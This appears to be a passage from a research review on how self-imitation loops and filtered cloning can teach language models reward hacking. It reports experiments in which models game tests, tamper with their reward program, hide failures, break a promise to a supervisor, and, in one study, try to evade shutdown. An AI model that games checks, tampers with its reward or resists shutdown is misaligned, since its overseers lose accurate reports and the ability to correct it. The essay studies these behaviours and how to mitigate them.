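Users' preferences may also change in response to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where users gradually come to like what the model shows them. Without real data, any output with a large enough head start can take over completely, even if users would originally have preferred another. A sufficient share of real data leads to the same stable mixture from every starting point. However, at a moderate sharpness of choice (τ = 1 in the paper's formula), the paper's bounds guarantee this only if selected outputs make up less than about 0.7% of the training data, although a much larger share might be safe in practice.

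### Evidence from deployed models

Corrêa and colleagues write that something similar has already happened, because GPT-3.5's training data included web texts that users had generated with GPT-3 and selected. Their only source is the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, which predates GPT-3.5 and so can't be evidence of how OpenAI trained it. Some GPT-3 output was probably on the web by then, but we can only guess how much of it entered the training data and whether users' selection improved GPT-3.5.

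The evidence for selected images is better. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users choose which to enlarge. Ferbach and colleagues point out that JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only pictures that users had enlarged. User-selected data therefore exists in a form developers can train on, but this doesn't show what happens over several generations of retraining.

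Companies also retrain on user data deliberately. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta refined chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 generations, partly with data from real users. The developers were trying to make the models more engaging and easier to steer, so the improvement was intended. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) lists upvotes, clicks, acceptance rates and session lengths as signals from which developers can infer a reward. These signals may favour engagement over accuracy.

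An accidental loop would have a much less reliable filter than VAL. Suppose users share 80% of the plans that work and 20% of those that don't, and the model starts with the 5.2% success rate of the Blocksworld experiment. About 82% of the shared plans would be wrong. A model that imitated them exactly would still improve, to an 18% success rate, because working plans are four times as likely to be shared. If users shared failures more often than successes, perhaps because they found them funny, the same loop would make the model worse.

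## What the loop teaches a model to pursue

A self-imitation loop strengthens any behaviour that passes its filter, including behaviour its developers didn't want. If the internet provider counts a conversation as a success when the customer clicks a button marked "solved", a chatbot can succeed by begging for the click without fixing anyone's connection. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

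After several rounds, the provider might claim that its chatbot scores higher than before. To show this, it only has to compare the chatbot's click rate with the original's, preferably on new customers.

A stronger claim is that the chatbot chooses answers for their effect on the score, which would make it goal-directed, with the score as its goal. To test this, the provider would have to change what earns the score. It could tell the chatbot that a case now counts as solved only if the customer doesn't call again within a week. A chatbot that aims at the score would then stop begging for clicks, while one that begs out of habit would continue.

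The strongest claim is that the chatbot pursues the score in unfamiliar situations, even against its developers' wishes. One test is whether it hides its failures when the provider asks for an honest report on them and it believes that the grader prefers good news. Most experiments on self-imitation loops measure only the score, but a few have looked for the other two kinds of pursuit.

### From flattery to tampering

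In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether small hacks lead to larger ones. They trained language models on a series of tasks in which cheating earned reward, from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to falsifying a checklist. In a final task used only for testing, the models had access to the program that calculated their reward. Some trained models altered the program, though very rarely.

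McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the series with gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI had already trained to be honest and harmless. On each task, the current model made many attempts, a program kept those that scored above a reward threshold, and the model was fine-tuned on them before the next task. Both groups call this expert iteration, but it uses no tree search and amounts to filtered cloning. Only hacks could pass the threshold, so the fine-tuning data contained no honest attempts.

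None of the three runs led the model to tamper with the reward. The support limit protected the model in two of them, which stopped after the second task because it produced too few hacks on the next task to train on.

The researchers then gave the model up to five attempts in one conversation. After each failure, they showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect. Only the successful attempt went into the training data. With the same amount of generated text, two of three runs now produced models that occasionally altered their reward function, even when tested without reflection.

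Reflection made rare hacks easier to find. Before any training, gpt-4o-mini never falsified the checklist for one of the harder tasks in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of conversations with reflection. For more capable models, the rate was as high as 97%.

These were small experiments on one model, and real training data would contain mostly honest work. McKee-Reid and colleagues note, however, that Denison's group found similar behaviour in a version that mixed in ordinary rewards for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They add that the model's reasoning was often less coherently deceptive than in their clearest examples. The model sometimes tried to finish the work on the checklist, although its instructions said it was too late.

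*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024) describes a longer loop with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to each prompt from four sets of tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answers. The scores rewarded behaviour such as sycophancy.

On four other sets of tasks, the model hacked 2.6 times as often after training as before. The increase ranged from one percentage point on the email assistant tasks to 19 points on the tasks where the model chose between two programs. In the programming tasks, one of the three tests was wrong, and the model could choose either a sound program that failed this test or a list of special cases that passed all three.

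The model's written reasoning also dealt more often with what the user believed and how someone would evaluate the answer. The researchers suggest that such reasoning helps the model succeed on many tasks, so training strengthens it more than any single trick, and that it carries over to new tasks.

The experiment therefore shows higher scores and some transfer to new tasks. It is weaker evidence that the model aims at the score, because the researchers tested the trained model only where hacking raised the score. The model might have kept hacking even if that no longer helped. In the programming task, the model was also told that the tests would decide its evaluation, so it may have chosen the special cases partly to follow instructions.

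### When a few hacks pass the filter

Hacks are rare in ordinary training data, but repeated selection can make them common. Suppose 1.2% of a model's attempts are hacks that always pass, and the rest are honest attempts that pass half the time. Exact filtered cloning doubles the odds of a hack each round. If honest attempts keep passing half the time, hacks make up 61% of attempts after seven rounds and 93% after ten.

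The 1.2% figure comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini try to solve about 16,000 number puzzles by editing a program, and kept the solutions that passed a test. The model could also edit the test, and sometimes did so when it couldn't solve the puzzle. These hacks made up 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions that passed.

The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on these solutions and then trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Without this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to hack during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on the filtered data, it hardly hacked at first, but by the end of reinforcement learning it hacked in 96% of its attempts. Llama3.1-8B went through the same training and hardly hacked.

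The hacking also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming tasks. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% to 38%. The model had disabled the check on the puzzles, but on HumanEval it copied expected answers from the tests into its programs. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general tendency to exploit tests as well as a particular trick. Another language model identified the HumanEval hacks, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

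When the researchers removed the hacks before the imitation stage, hacking stayed close to zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model also solved 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other countermeasure they tried. The original examples came from a teacher rather than the model, but a self-imitation loop with the same filter would let the same kind of hack through.

Training on hacks can even affect behaviour unrelated to scores. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, fine-tuned models on harmless hacks. GPT-4.1 then fantasised about establishing a dictatorship and tried to evade shutdown, though its training examples showed neither behaviour.

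### Hacking without any hacks in the data

Removing every hack isn't always enough. Azarbal and colleagues (*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each had one wrong test. In the prompt, they urged the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the wrong ones, and 28% of its solutions did so. The researchers discarded these and checked the rest by hand, leaving 146 honest solutions and the reasoning that led to them.

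They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions without the prompt that had encouraged hacking. The model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When they kept the encouraging prompt in the training data, hacking fell.

Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning. In half of the honest solutions, the model mentioned the tests in its reasoning, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass them. In one solution, the model considered a workaround for a wrong test before deciding to write the correct program. The program passed the filter, and training reinforced the reasoning along with it.

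Suppose, for example, that a model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its attempts under an ordinary prompt and in 50% under the encouraging one. Attempts with such thoughts end in a hack 60% of the time, and other attempts do so 2% of the time. The model therefore hacks in about 8% of attempts under the ordinary prompt. After the filter removes the hacks produced under the encouraging prompt, 29% of the remaining solutions still contain thoughts about the tests. If training on these solutions teaches the model to think about tests that often but doesn't change what such thoughts lead to, hacking rises to 19%. If the model were instead trained on honest solutions written under the ordinary prompt, hacking would fall to 4.5%.

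The effect depends on incomplete learning, because a model that reproduced the 146 solutions exactly would think about the tests and then always write an honest program. One reader of the post suggested that training changes a model's reasoning more easily than the link between its reasoning and its answer. Another predicted that much longer training would eventually reduce hacking.

Another possible cause is statistical traces in a model's outputs, which can influence a model of the same kind even when the text looks innocent. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often hacked before this training. But in every model, hacking ended up higher than when the encouraging prompt stayed in the training data. So the traces can't explain the whole effect, though they may add to it in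 GPT-4o-mini. Training on the programs without the reasoning would be a more direct test.

Azarbal and colleagues do not think this effect is why today's leading models hack. They found it in one programming task and a multiple-choice version of that task. The effect also requires the prompt to change between generating the data and training on it. The basic self-imitation loop keeps the prompt the same, but STaR's rationalisation changes it by deleting the hint before training. A filter that checks only results cannot detect how else the hint affected the reasoning.

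### Changing the prompt on purpose

The same mechanism can work in the developers' favour. In *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of the prompts. The model writes its answers under instructions that discourage a hack, then trains on them under instructions that permit it. Honest answers become examples of not cheating even when permitted, and any remaining hacks become examples of cheating only when the prompt allows it.

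In one test, they selected the highest-scoring of 50 answers using a measure that was easy to game. Hacking increased whenever they used the same prompt for generation and training, even if it discouraged hacking, and fell when the training prompt was more permissive than the generation prompt. They also ran three rounds of filtered cloning with a score that rewarded both quality and sycophancy. Changing the prompt between generation and training reduced sycophancy without lowering quality. The trained models followed instructions slightly less well in some tests, and the researchers warn that the effect may weaken over long training runs. The 2026 conference version, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, adds a test in which models could overwrite the function that evaluated them. The method reduced this behavior too.

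In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) change only the training prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programs that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test, and added a request to hard-code the answer to each prompt. Under an ordinary prompt, the resulting model hacked less and solved more problems correctly than one trained without the request. In a test with sycophancy, changing the wording of the request from "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if the above ..." made the method much less effective.

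Inoculation also complicates one of Azarbal's comparisons. Training on honest solutions without the encouraging prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with the prompt. But keeping a request for hacks in the training prompt is inoculation, so the model trained on hacks probably learned less hacking than it would have from the same data without the prompt.

According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but the method protects only partly against hacking in reinforcement learning. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with being a well-aligned AI, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to hack.

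### Changing what a model believes about its grader

None of these experiments shows whether a model hacks out of habit or to pursue the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests this by changing what a model believes about its grader and measuring whether its behaviour changes to match.

One experiment used two copies of a model, each fine-tuned on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python while OpenAI's leadership prefers the longer form. The second learned the reverse. If the first copy wrote compact loops in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed only the leadership's preference would produce a gap in the opposite direction.

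The researchers applied this test at several points in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. The gap stayed comparatively small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership.

In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the job. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more late in training than early on.

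As a check, the researchers measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, but it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

This is the best evidence here that training for reward can make a model pursue what it believes a grader wants, even against its developers' stated wishes. However, it comes from reinforcement learning, not a self-imitation loop. The measure also does not show why the model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake or seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding further modification.

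### Repeated selection as reinforcement learning

One view is that repeated selection is a form of reinforcement learning and carries the same risks. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) expect fine-tuning on a model's own high-reward outputs to be essentially the same as a direct reinforcement learning update. Corrêa and colleagues argue something similar about training on outputs that users selected, where no one has specified the reward.

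The experiments with gpt-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo support this view. Every training step in both was imitation, yet the models carried hacks over to tasks they had never trained on. Reward hacking does not require a hidden plan, since a loophole and enough optimisation are sufficient, as Khalifa and colleagues point out.

The match between cloning and the policy gradient assumes that the model generates its data and trains under the same prompt. Azarbal and colleagues changed the prompt, so their update was no longer the gradient of the approved behaviour. They approved only honest programs, which should have reduced hacking if rewards alone determined what the model learned, but hacking did not fall. To predict a loop's effect, developers have to know the prompt and the reasoning as well as the reward.

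### The model as a predictor of successful text

Hubinger and colleagues also consider a more reassuring possibility. A language model starts as a predictor of text, and a prompt determines which text it predicts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) might work the same way as a prompt, leaving a model that predicts the kind of text people would reward. They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. If it is true, developers can try to choose a safe kind of text for the model to predict. If training has instead produced an agent with its own goal, changing the prompt may not stop it from pursuing that goal.

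The hypothesis holds for any finite number of rounds of filtered cloning if the model makes a single decision and training is exact. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by its success rate, so after ten rounds the provider's chatbot gives the answers its original version would predict, given that they had worked for ten customers out of ten. This result does not cover how a network behaves on unfamiliar tasks, where a learned goal would matter most.

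Hubinger and colleagues see two ways in which training could turn a predictor into an agent. First, a model needs some way of representing how people plan in order to predict them, and training could lead it to use the same planning process to choose its own actions. Second, the description of the desired text could become so complicated that the network could more easily represent a simple goal and a way of working out what earns reward.

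They recommend keeping the model close to the original, for example with a KL penalty, which discourages large changes to its probabilities. In theory, reinforcement learning with this penalty amounts to updating the original model's predictions on new evidence. Ferbach and colleagues showed that retraining on selected outputs without real data weakens the model's tie to the original with every round.

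Decision transformers may have an advantage because the user can request a moderate return instead of the highest one. The online version lost much of this control on the Hopper task, where requests for low returns eventually produced high ones.

The predictor view can explain both kinds of experiment. A model that imitates sycophantic answers may come to predict the behaviour of an assistant that cheats. Reasoning about tests that nobody asked for is also evidence of such an assistant, even if the final program is honest. This would also explain why inoculation works, since a hack written on request is weak evidence of the writer's character. GPT-4.1's talk of dictatorship looks more like playing a character than trying to earn reward.

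But finding such an explanation afterwards is easier than making a prediction. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the same rewards could lead a model to predict either a helpful AI or an AI that pretends to be helpful. Training a model on its own outputs adds to the problem, because it makes the model more likely to predict an AI than a person. A model that accurately predicts a reward-seeking AI would behave like one, so a predictor is not necessarily safe.

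### Reward as a way of forming habits

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever led to it, but does not automatically become the model's goal. If people reward a robot for putting away rubbish, they strengthen its tendency to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. When the robot later learns that pressing a button delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to press the button.

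Turner thinks selecting for reward doesn't change this, because it also selects for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is always the only red one, training selects for going to red things as strongly as it selects for getting reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

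Turner, who mentored Azarbal's project, counts its result as support for this account because training strengthened the reasoning behind the approved programs. Some readers of the post disagreed about how much it shows. The written reasoning became more common after training, but the network might produce it through different internal processes than before. Others said that the result follows from how policy gradients work, or that researchers had long expected models to earn high rewards for the wrong reasons.

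Tampering was rare in the series of gameable tasks, which also fits Turner's view, since a model that valued reward above all else should have tampered far more often once it had the chance. But a habit can involve thinking about reward. GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned more about its evaluation after 15 rounds, and Turner's essay describes how rewarding such thoughts could turn an agent into a reward optimizer. Turner considers this unlikely, partly because an agent will usually have learned other values first. However, pretraining exposes language models to text about rewards and graders before this training begins. Turner noted in 2022 that the essay had not analysed how pretraining would change the argument.

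*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The results for o3 partly support this position, because the model's choices increasingly followed its beliefs about the grader. In one example from the same study, a model late in its training was asked for an odd number, saw a stray note that a grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4. It chose reward over the task, but one example cannot show that it does so reliably, as Turner's definition requires. The question is even more open for self-imitation loops, and repeating the test by Højmark and colleagues after each round of filtered cloning would investigate it directly.
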